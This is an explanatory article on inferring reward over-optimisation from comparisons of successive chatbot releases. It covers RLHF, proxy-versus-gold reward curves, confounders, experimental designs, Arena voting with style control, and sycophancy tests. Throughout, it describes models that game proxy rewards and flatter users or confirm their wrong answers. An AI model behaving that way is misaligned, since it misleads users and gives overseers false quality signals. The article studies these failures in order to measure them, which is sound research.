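# Inferring proxy over-optimisation from comparisons between successive versions of deployed chatbots

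## What is compared and what is being inferred

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep changing the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, often without changing the name. They train these models partly on reward signals, which are numerical scores for how good an answer is. A score may come from users' thumbs-up ratings, a second model that predicts what people will like, or a program that checks the result. All of these only approximate what users need. Training too hard on one of them can make answers worse while the score keeps improving, which researchers call over-optimisation. People outside the company cannot see the score, but they can compare successive released versions and try to infer whether over-optimisation caused a decline.

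Typically, a new version of a chatbot praises weak business plans or gives less substantial answers than the previous one, and somebody says that the company trained it too hard on user approval. This causal claim takes several steps to justify. The chatbot's behaviour must have changed, not just the user's patience with it. The change must be for the worse by some standard other than taste. It must come from training rather than the software around the model, and specifically from too much pressure on a reward signal that was useful up to a point.

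Complaints alone do not show whether a chatbot has changed. In 2023 many users were sure that GPT-4 had got worse, and according to a widely shared rumour, OpenAI had degraded it to save computing costs, which OpenAI denied. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) reported in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that sceptics of the rumour attributed the complaints to people noticing more of a chatbot's limitations as they use it more.

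### How a company makes an assistant

Pre-training, the first stage, adjusts the weights of a neural network (the numbers that determine its output) until the network is good at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than conversing. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which also went through the later stages, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

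Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to imitate example answers one token at a time, and the model learns the form of a reply. Preference tuning uses judgments about which whole answers are better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several of the model's answers to a prompt, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the same kind of comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces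 the reward model with a checking program, so that the reward depends on, for example, whether the solution to a mathematics problem is right.

Developers who use a reward model rarely maximise its raw score. Lambert writes the quantity that training raises as

r = r_θ − λ r_reg

where r_θ is the reward model's score, r_reg is a penalty and λ is the penalty's weight. The usual penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the model it started from, a gap that researchers measure as KL divergence. This gives "too hard" a fairly concrete meaning. With many training steps, or a small λ, the model can travel a long way from its starting point in pursuit of the score.

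Preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards use reward signals. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning train the model to imitate text, so faults that arise in those stages are not over-optimisation in the sense used here.

Not every assistant goes through every training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its Think models went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, while its RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to RLVR. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference tuning entirely for reasoning and agent work. Commercial developers seldom run the sequence just once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a continuing process in which preference data, safety policies and reward models keep changing.

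The stages also differ in how much computing they take, which affects what a company is likely to have redone between two versions. Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 47 days of pre-training, including two short stages at the end, and about 9 days of post-training. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, Lambert gives 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning against 2.8 million for pre-training the underlying model, though he adds that the share spent on post-training has grown quickly since. Narayanan and Kapoor drew a rule of thumb from this gap, which is that each round of fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, meaning what it does with a given prompt, but not its capabilities, meaning what it can do at all, which come from pre-training.

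The part of that rule about capabilities is now less reliable. Lambert cites a small open model, OLMoE Instruct, whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 after an update that was essentially new post-training. A jump or fall in test scores alone is therefore poor evidence of a new base model.

### What goes into one update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most detailed public account of how a deployed chatbot changes. The company wrote it after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. In the year or so after launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training. Staff often test many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combine them into a single model and evaluate it for launch.

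Training starts from a base model, continues with supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people or by existing models, and ends with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The choice of signals and how they are weighted shape the model's behaviour.

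Comparing successive versions is difficult because they differ by several changes at once, and changes that looked harmless individually may interact. The influence of user approval can grow because OpenAI trains on it more or because some other signal now counts for less. Some of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also come from existing models, so a newer model could learn by imitation a habit that an older one acquired from a reward.

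### Proxy reward, gold reward and over-optimisation

Suppose a language school pays its tutors a bonus based on the star ratings students give after each lesson. At first the tutors prepare better and explain more clearly, so ratings rise and students learn more. After a few months the tutors have run out of easy improvements, so they raise ratings by praising every sentence and dropping the hard exercises. Ratings keep rising, but students learn less than they did in the first few months.

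The star rating is the proxy reward, the score that the incentive raises. What the students learn is the gold reward, the real quality that the rating should track. Nobody can measure the gold reward directly, and even an exam only approximates it. Over-optimisation is the stage at which further effort to raise the proxy reward lowers the gold reward. The terms follow Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who treat the effect as a case of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the proxy and the true objective are correlated over some range of behaviour, so raising one at first raises the other, until training moves the system out of that range.

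For a chatbot, the proxy reward may be a reward model's output or users' thumbs-up ratings. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on the subject, lists traits common in the writing of over-optimised models: stock phrases, hedging, needless apologies, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. These signs justify little more than suspicion, because each can have other causes.

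An over-optimised model has become better at earning the proxy reward, on new prompts as well as old ones. An overfitted model, by contrast, has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. The standard test for overfitting, which is to check the reward on fresh data, will therefore not detect over-optimisation.

Three other faults can look like over-optimisation from outside. One is a badly chosen reward. If the school had paid tutors for every minute they spent talking, students might have learned less from the first week onward, and stopping sooner would not have helped. A developer can fix over-optimisation, however, by training less on the same signal. Because every proxy reward is somewhat wrong, distinguishing the two faults depends on whether pursuing the reward ever helped.

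A bug is different again, as when the school's software credits stars to the wrong tutor. So is a deliberate trade-off, as when a school shortens its lessons to keep fees down, knowing that students will learn less in each. One update can contain both. On 10 January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company cut the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at its Standard and Light settings, because users preferred faster replies. The same update accidentally lowered the Extended setting, which OpenAI restored on 4 February. During those 25 days, a user who found the answers shallower could have been seeing the effect of the deliberate change if they used Standard or Light, or of the mistake if they used Extended.

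Critics have often blamed training for behaviour that was partly the result of a trade-off. In 2023 Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program, and people blamed "too much RLHF". Lambert considers that diagnosis inaccurate. The refusals also reflected system prompts (standing instructions given to the model before the user's first message), and the developers had chosen a cautious balance between safety and usefulness in their data guidelines.

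### Names, snapshots and who can see what

Here, a version is any release of a chatbot that users or developers can reach, whether or not it has its own name. Developers reach models through an API, an interface that lets their programs send prompts directly. In an API, a snapshot is a version with a fixed name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, that the provider promises not to change. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a new version at any time. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page explains that the alias chat-latest leads to the Instant model currently in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* has four entries for releases or updates of chat-latest between 5 May and 6 August 2026. A study that queried chat-latest in mid-May and again in mid-August would have compared different models under one name.

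The format of a model name doesn't show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. For Anthropic's earlier models, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that points to the newest dated snapshot. But claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*.

Even when a snapshot fixes a model's weights, behaviour can change because of the serving layer between the weights and the user. This layer consists of the system prompt, the filters that block some prompts and answers, the routing that decides which model handles a request, and the settings and infrastructure. Anthropic promises constant weights for each model name but warns that changes to its router, safety classifiers or sampling logic (the step that picks each next token from the model's probabilities) occasionally alter behaviour slightly. If behaviour changes under the same model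 name, the company considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause.

How much of this a person can observe depends on where they stand.

| | User of the app | User of the API | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the current app version | yes | only where an alias or snapshot offers it | yes |
| Answers from an earlier version | in saved chats | until the provider retires the snapshot | yes |
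| System prompt | no | writes their own | yes |
| Filters, routing, infrastructure | through notices, if any | through notices, if any | yes |
| Changes that make up an update | release notes | changelog | yes |
| Proxy reward during training | no | no | yes |
| Gold reward | no | no | only through approximations |

Release notes can give little detail about what changed. In August 2024 OpenAI opened its note on a GPT-4o update with the joking phrase "Bug fixes and performance improvements", then said it would have liked to explain how the answers differed, but that measuring and communicating such changes was still a research problem. Users of the same app may also have different models. When ChatGPT moved to GPT-6 in October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* assigned GPT-6 Sol to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and GPT-6 Luna to the Free and Go plans, so two people comparing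 impressions of "the new ChatGPT" may be describing different systems.

An API user can do much better by sending the same prompts to two snapshots, under identical instructions, as often as the budget allows. Only the developer has the training records, internal test results, expert testers' impressions, and results of A/B tests, in which a small share of users gets the new model and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Yet OpenAI calls its internal test sets a proxy for how useful a model is, so even the developer can measure the gold reward only indirectly. Open projects are an exception. Ettinger and colleagues released the data, training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) for every stage of Olmo 3, so anyone can study the kinds of records that commercial developers keep private.

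For most deployed chatbots, then, the outsider has two sets of answers and a short notice from the company. Other changes made between the versions, called confounders, could explain the same difference in the answers. The new version may have a new base model. It may have newer training data, as GPT-4o did in January 2025, when OpenAI moved the end date of its data from November 2023 to June 2024. The company may have rewritten the system prompt, as OpenAI did in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, or adjusted the safety filters. It may also have made an unannounced update, so that the two versions compared are not the ones their names suggest.

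## What over-optimisation predicts, and why two versions cannot show it directly

The over-optimisation hypothesis is about the whole course of training, but a released version is only one point on that course. It is easiest to work out what the hypothesis predicts for two such points from an experiment in which researchers could observe the whole course.

### The experiment behind the curve

Measuring real quality with human judges is expensive, because fitting a curve takes many measurements and each measurement takes many judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (weights) and defined its score as the gold reward. They used these scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict these preferences,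 and used the smaller models' scores as the proxy reward. The answers came from GPT-3 models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs and 6 billion in a few.

The researchers raised the proxy reward in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model, with its weights unchanged, writes n answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n selects more strongly for proxy reward. With both methods, the average gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

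Individual questions do not follow this pattern neatly. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Of 100 answers, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34. Of 30,000 answers, it was a description of a pothole, whose gold reward of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions, so a few striking answers from a chatbot are very weak evidence of where it is on the curve.

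### Distance from the start, and the two peaks

The researchers measured how far the model had moved from its starting point by KL divergence. Each answer written by the trained model has a probability under that model and a probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over many such answers, of the natural logarithm (log) of the first probability divided by the second. It is zero if the two models are identical. If the trained model made each of its answers 20 times as likely as the starting model did, it would be log 20, or about 3. For best-of-n sampling, a formula gives the KL divergence directly as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

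Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let the starting model's gold reward be zero. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold reward R well:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The values of a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how fast the losses build up. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that it still held.

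Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope of the best-of-n curve is a − 2b·d, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b). The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is a − b − b·log d, so it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b·e^(a/b − 1). The best-of-n curve loses all its gains by twice its peak distance, and the reinforcement learning curve by e (about 2.7) times its peak distance. The researchers acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

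Picking the best of several answers shows why quality at first rises in proportion to d. Suppose a model writes N answers whose quality follows a bell curve. The best will be roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, and picking it produces a KL divergence of about log N. The gain therefore grows in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that no method can gain faster in a simplified setting of this kind.

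The later fall needs a separate explanation, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to answers unlike those the reward model saw in training. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may give higher scores for length itself. Hard optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, past the point where extra words help.

### What later work changed

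Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy reward model from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of that number. This growth is slow, but a developer who retrains a reward model on more judgments still moves to a new curve with a higher peak. Aouad and colleagues selected among answers from an unchanged model and used no human judges, so their result applies more directly to best-of-n sampling than to a trained chatbot.

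*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results, but a quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The rise and fall of the gold reward is therefore better established than either exact formula.

The effect of model size is less settled. Gao and colleagues found that the 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter models peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares this result with a later finding that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimises less than a 1-billion-parameter one. If the later finding holds generally, changing the base model may also change how much training is too much.

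An imperfect proxy reward need not produce a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is too high by the same amount for every answer. This proxy ranks answers exactly as the gold reward does, so selecting harder on it cannot systematically make the answers worse. Random error may not produce a peak either. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise both follow bell curves, the expected gold reward keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly. If the gold reward and noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward raises the expected gold reward by half a point.

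*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses best-of-n sampling and related methods mathematically. Under the paper's conditions, the gold reward has at most one turning point as optimisation gets stronger, so it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The outcome depends largely on how common very large errors in the proxy are. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful if extreme errors are rarer than extreme real quality, but becomes useless and then harmful as those errors become relatively more common. An imperfect reward therefore leads to over-optimisation only if its errors are large in the answers that training makes more common.

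### A worked example

With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the best-of-n curve is R(d) = d(1 − 0.1d), which peaks at d = 5 with a gold reward of 2.5. Versions at d = 4 and d = 6 both have a gold reward of 2.4 (4 × 0.6 and 6 × 0.4). Users would find them equally good, but only the version at d = 6 is over-optimised, so the developer could improve it by training less and the other by training more.

Now suppose the developer builds a better reward model, which raises a to 1.3, and trains the next version to d = 9. This version scores 9 × (1.3 − 0.9) = 3.6, well above the highest score possible with the old reward model. But the new curve peaks at d = 6.5, with a gold reward of about 4.2, so the developer has again trained too far. A worse reward model can produce the opposite result. If a = 0.8 and training stops at d = 3, the new version scores only 1.5, although it has not reached its peak.

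| Reward model | d | Gold reward | Peak of that curve | Over-optimised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 4 | 2.4 | 2.5 at d = 5 | no |
| a = 1 | 6 | 2.4 | 2.5 at d = 5 | yes |
| a = 1.3 | 9 | 3.6 | 4.2 at d = 6.5 | yes |
| a = 0.8 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 at d = 4 | no |

A rise or fall in quality between versions therefore does not prove whether the newer one is over-optimised. A version is over-optimised if slightly less training on the same signal would have produced a better model, which depends on the slope of its curve at the point where training stopped. Comparing two versions gives only the difference in quality between two points, which may lie on different curves.

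The example uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, and the largest experiment by Gao and colleagues reached only about d = 3.2. The example also changes only a, whereas their better reward models changed both a and b for best-of-n sampling and mainly lowered b for reinforcement learning, but the peak moves in either case.

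Experiments with repeated rounds of RLHF show the same pattern. Gao and colleagues first worked out what repetition should do in theory. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, trains a new reward model for each, and a and b stay the same. Each round contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The last term is the benefit of using new reward models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. In the first round, the average gold reward collapsed below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 (a d of about 14). By the fourth round, the best method gave much higher gold rewards and avoided the collapse, but some over-optimisation remained with every method.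 Successive releases made this way could therefore keep improving even if each one was somewhat over-optimised.

Wolf and colleagues also found that when they started each round of training from the latest model, rather than from the model before any RLHF, the model failed to recover from over-optimisation in earlier rounds. A fault in a new release may therefore have begun in the training of an older one.

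### What an outsider lacks

To place two chatbots on such a curve, an outsider would need to know each one's proxy reward, gold reward, and distance d from its starting model. Providers publish none of these. Substitutes exist for the two rewards, but d is harder to replace. Calculating it requires answer probabilities from both the trained model and the model just before preference tuning or reinforcement learning, which a commercial developer does not normally release. Comparing the answers of two released versions does not give d, because it measures how far the versions are from each other rather than how far each is from its own starting model.

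Even the true value of d might mislead. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain in quality, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare training methods. Some changes to a model raise its KL divergence without affecting either reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) discusses an extreme case. If very high proxy scores are not vanishingly rare, the average proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence stays arbitrarily small. A small d therefore does not guarantee that the proxy reward still tracks quality.

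An outsider also cannot assume that two versions lie on the same curve. Retraining the reward model, collecting more judgments or starting from a different model can each produce a new one. The curves also describe training on a single fixed reward model, whereas OpenAI combines several reward signals and can change their weights between updates. Even if two versions did lie on the same curve, they would supply only two points, and showing a rise followed by a fall takes at least three.

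The experiments also differ from a real chatbot in that the gold reward is itself a model's score, and the proxy learns directly from it. Human raters sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want, so a real proxy can be wrong even when it predicts the raters perfectly. Gao and colleagues say that their experiment leaves out this source of over-optimisation. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) replaces the gold model with repeated human ratings, but only to predict the effect of small movements away from the starting model.

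### One difference, several unknown causes

So far the only changes have been to the reward and the amount of training. Real updates often change other things too. Suppose a company makes k changes between two versions. For any measured behaviour Y, such as the share of answers that flatter the user,

Y(new) − Y(old) = E₁ + E₂ + … + E_k + interactions

where E₁ is the effect that the first change would have had by itself on the old version, and so on. The interactions are whatever the changes do only in combination. Chance variation in the answers adds an error on top. With five changes there are 5 separate effects and 26 possible interactions, and the outsider has a single number from which to recover all 31. This is the attribution problem. More prompts make that number more precise but cannot split it into its parts.

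A hypothetical update makes only two changes: a friendlier system prompt and more weight on users' ratings during training. The table gives the number of flattering answers per 100 prompts for each combination.

| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weight on ratings | 10 | 12 |
| Higher weight on ratings | 13 | 30 |

An outsider who compares the releases sees flattering answers rise from 10 to 30. The new prompt alone adds 2 of the 20 extra answers, and the new weighting alone adds 3. The other 15 appear only when both changes are present, so they can't be attributed to either one alone.

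### Designs that could separate the causes

The most direct design is to change one component and keep everything else the same. In the invented update, the developer would retrain the old version with the higher weight on ratings, keep the old system prompt and find a rise from 10 to 13. This shows the effect of the higher weight alone, but not its effect in combination with the new prompt.

A researcher must test combinations to find interactions. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) makes this argument for a coding agent with four optional components, which have 16 possible combinations. The paper tested a balanced half of these, chosen so that each component's effect would not be mixed up with the interaction of any two others, and then three more configurations.

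*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used a similar plan to test five changes to small language models, training 16 of the 32 possible combinations twice each. The largest gains mostly added up, but smaller interactions also appeared in both sets of runs. The study measured how well the models predicted text, so it does not show how large interactions are in a chatbot's manners. Running only some of the combinations makes certain effects impossible to separate, a problem statisticians call aliasing. A comparison of two releases is the extreme case, because it aliases every change with every other.

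Another design starts from the new version and reverses one change. In the invented update, restoring the old weight on ratings while keeping the new prompt would reduce flattering answers from 30 to 12, a drop of 18, whereas applying the new weight to the old version added only 3. Both figures are correct, but the 18 is more useful for repairing the new version and the 3 for deciding whether to alter the old one. A rollback withdraws a whole release, so it reverses every change at once and cannot separate their effects.

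Reversing a change to training also takes more care than editing a system prompt. Continuing to train the faulty model with the old settings may not remove what it has learned, as the failed recovery in Wolf and colleagues' experiments suggests. A clean reversal requires returning to a checkpoint from before the change and training again from there.

A dose-response design varies the amount of one cause. The developer trains several copies of a model on the same proxy reward, varying only the amount of optimisation, then measures the proxy and gold rewards for each. Over-optimisation predicts that the proxy reward keeps rising with the dose while the gold reward rises and then falls. If the gold reward falls from the smallest dose onward, a badly chosen reward is the better explanation. If the fault stays the same at every dose, something else probably caused it.

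A developer can vary the dose by changing the strength of the KL penalty, the n in best-of-n sampling, or the number of training steps. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) considers the first two and shows that stronger optimisation makes a behaviour more common if that behaviour is over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers. Sycophancy can therefore increase with the dose even while overall quality is still improving, so a developer needs to measure both. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a stronger KL penalty affected the gold reward much as stopping earlier did, though they warn that this may depend on other training settings.

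Checkpoints from a single run can provide a rough dose-response series. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports three checkpoints from early in the training of a legal reasoning model. Between steps 15 and 45, the KL divergence rose from 0.0009 to 0.0073 and the proxy reward from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test examples fell from 50% to 33%. An outsider who saw only the model's answers could have seen the fall in accuracy but not the rise in proxy reward that links it to training. But the three readings show no rise in accuracy before the fall, so they fit a reward that was bad from the start as well as one that the researchers optimised for too long.

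The remaining design compares the versions on outcomes that only one suspected cause should affect. Suppose the suspected causes are a new base model and heavier training on users' ratings. A new base model might change which recent events the chatbot can answer questions about. Training on ratings should not change this, but it should increase whatever raters reward, such as praise. More praise with no change in coverage of recent events would therefore favour the ratings explanation. This design is the easiest for outsiders because it needs only the released versions and a well-chosen set of prompts.

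Measuring specific outcomes can reveal damage that an overall score hides. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that robots trained with a learned visual reward completed more tasks as training went on, but that one kind of failure also became more common. The researchers could see both changes because they measured them in the simulator, independently of the reward. A chatbot might likewise solve more problems overall while giving worse advice to people who want reassurance. However, it is hard to find an outcome with only one plausible cause. Longer answers, for example, may come from a reward model that scores length too highly, from longer examples in supervised fine-tuning, or from a line in the system prompt.

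## Choosing measures to stand in for the training reward and for real quality

An outsider needs one observable measure to stand in for the proxy reward and another for the gold reward. Measures of approval, such as votes between two answers, should rise with a proxy reward that depends on what people like. Measures of quality, such as the share of correct answers, should track the gold reward more closely. If training on approval went too far between two versions, the newer one should do better on approval and worse on quality. The November 2024 release of GPT-4o fits this pattern, since it rose in a public ranking based on votes but scored lower on some tests.

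If measures of the training reward rise while measures of real quality fall, the newer version deserves a closer look. This pattern doesn't establish over-optimisation, because a badly chosen reward or a deliberate trade-off can also produce it. If both kinds of measure fall, a bug or a failed update is more likely. If both rise, the newer version may still be over-optimised.

### Blind votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website, started by university researchers in 2023, that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two models. The visitor can continue both conversations, then votes for one model, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted.

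The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength ξ and sets the probability that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that these strengths are usually published on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1. On that scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 20-point lead about 53%. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so anyone comparing two versions should take both scores from the same day's table.

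A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose scores are higher by more than the statistical uncertainty, so several models can share a rank. Where scores are close together, a small change in a model's score can shift its rank by many places.

Arena votes are only a rough substitute for the ratings a company trains on. Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between Arena voters and expert raters, but conversations in their data averaged 1.3 turns, so the data would contain little sign of a chatbot slowly giving in to a user over a long conversation.

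One clear advantage of votes between two answers over ratings of single answers is that they are less affected when users become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change in that time. On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", and this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But when voters did pick a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. The rise in "both are bad" votes also appeared among returning voters, tracked by an identifier derived from their network address, so harsher people joining the site were not its only cause.

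Comparing one version's thumbs-up rate in spring with its successor's in autumn may show a decline caused entirely by changes in the raters. Showing people both versions at the same time avoids most of this problem. Another remedy is to keep collecting ratings of models that never change and subtract the drift in those ratings. When Chen and colleagues estimated each model's drift from votes on the other models, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

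### Length, formatting and tone

Length is the best studied of the features that are easy to count and tend to win approval whether or not they make an answer better. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with RLHF on three sets of preferences: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack) and machine-made preferences between conversational replies (RLCD). Answers became longer in all three cases. To separate the effect of length from other changes, the researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the proxy reward rose within each group. They also repeated the training, replacing the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length.

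| Preferences | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with reward model | Win rate with length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are against the model before RLHF. A reward formula based only on length did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of judgments. But picking the longest of eight answers from the pre-RLHF model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, so training on the length formula must have changed more than the length of the answers. The judges were OpenAI models imitating human raters, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may themselves favour length.

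Human voters on the Arena show a similar preference. In August 2024 the site's operators added "style control", which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. They kept the Bradley-Terry calculation but added terms for differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. For length, the term is a scaled version of

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

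so that 20 extra tokens count for much more in a short answer than in a long one. The calculation then estimates how far each feature sways votes, along with how strong each model is once these features are accounted for. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of lists (0.031), with headers and bold text lower still. When the operators left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be long.

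Style control lowered GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The version of GPT-4o then in ChatGPT stayed first. For comparing versions, the change in a model's rank under style control is more useful than either rank alone. If a new version rises in the ordinary ranking but not in the adjusted one, the gain probably came from presentation.

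Style control can also remove credit for real quality. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes the answer both longer and better. The adjusted score is still closer to a measure of quality than the ordinary one, but both are based on votes by people who may not have checked the answers.

Arena's later extension, *Sentiment Control*, covers tone and emojis. A Gemini model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat negative ones 78% of the time and neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost more often than not to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, which the site's operators attribute to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Like style control, this analysis is observational, and cheerful answers may sometimes also be better.

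### Agreement with the user

Length and formatting can be seen in the answer itself, but sycophancy can be identified only by comparing the answer with what the user believes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* lists several forms, including confirming a mistaken calculation, accepting a flawed premise and echoing the user's political position. If raters tend to prefer answers that match their own assumptions, a reward model trained on their judgments can learn to reward agreement in general.

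A simple way to measure sycophancy is to ask the same question with and without the user's opinion. One prompt might ask for 17 × 24, and another might add that the user got 418. A chatbot that answers 408 to the first prompt but confirms 418 in the second can do the arithmetic but abandons the right answer to agree with the user. The test should also include users who are right, since otherwise a version that contradicts everybody would look like an improvement. Researchers have built sycophancy benchmarks of this kind, so outsiders don't have to write their own prompts.

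A chatbot's agreement with a user who is wrong may raise approval, but it is also a failure of quality. An outsider who treats an increase in such agreement as a sign of rising approval therefore needs a different measure to show that quality fell. Otherwise, a single change will appear to confirm both that approval rose and that quality fell.

### Measures closer to real quality

The easiest way to measure quality is with questions that have known answers, such as mathematics problems, factual questions or programming tasks with tests. Style does not affect whether these answers are correct, but it can affect whether the scoring program recognises them. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that when Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, began to accept multiple-choice replies in the form "The best answer is A", its index for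 Meta's Llama 4 Scout model rose from 36 to 43. A new version that only phrases its answers differently could therefore appear much less capable. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong is usually enough to catch this.

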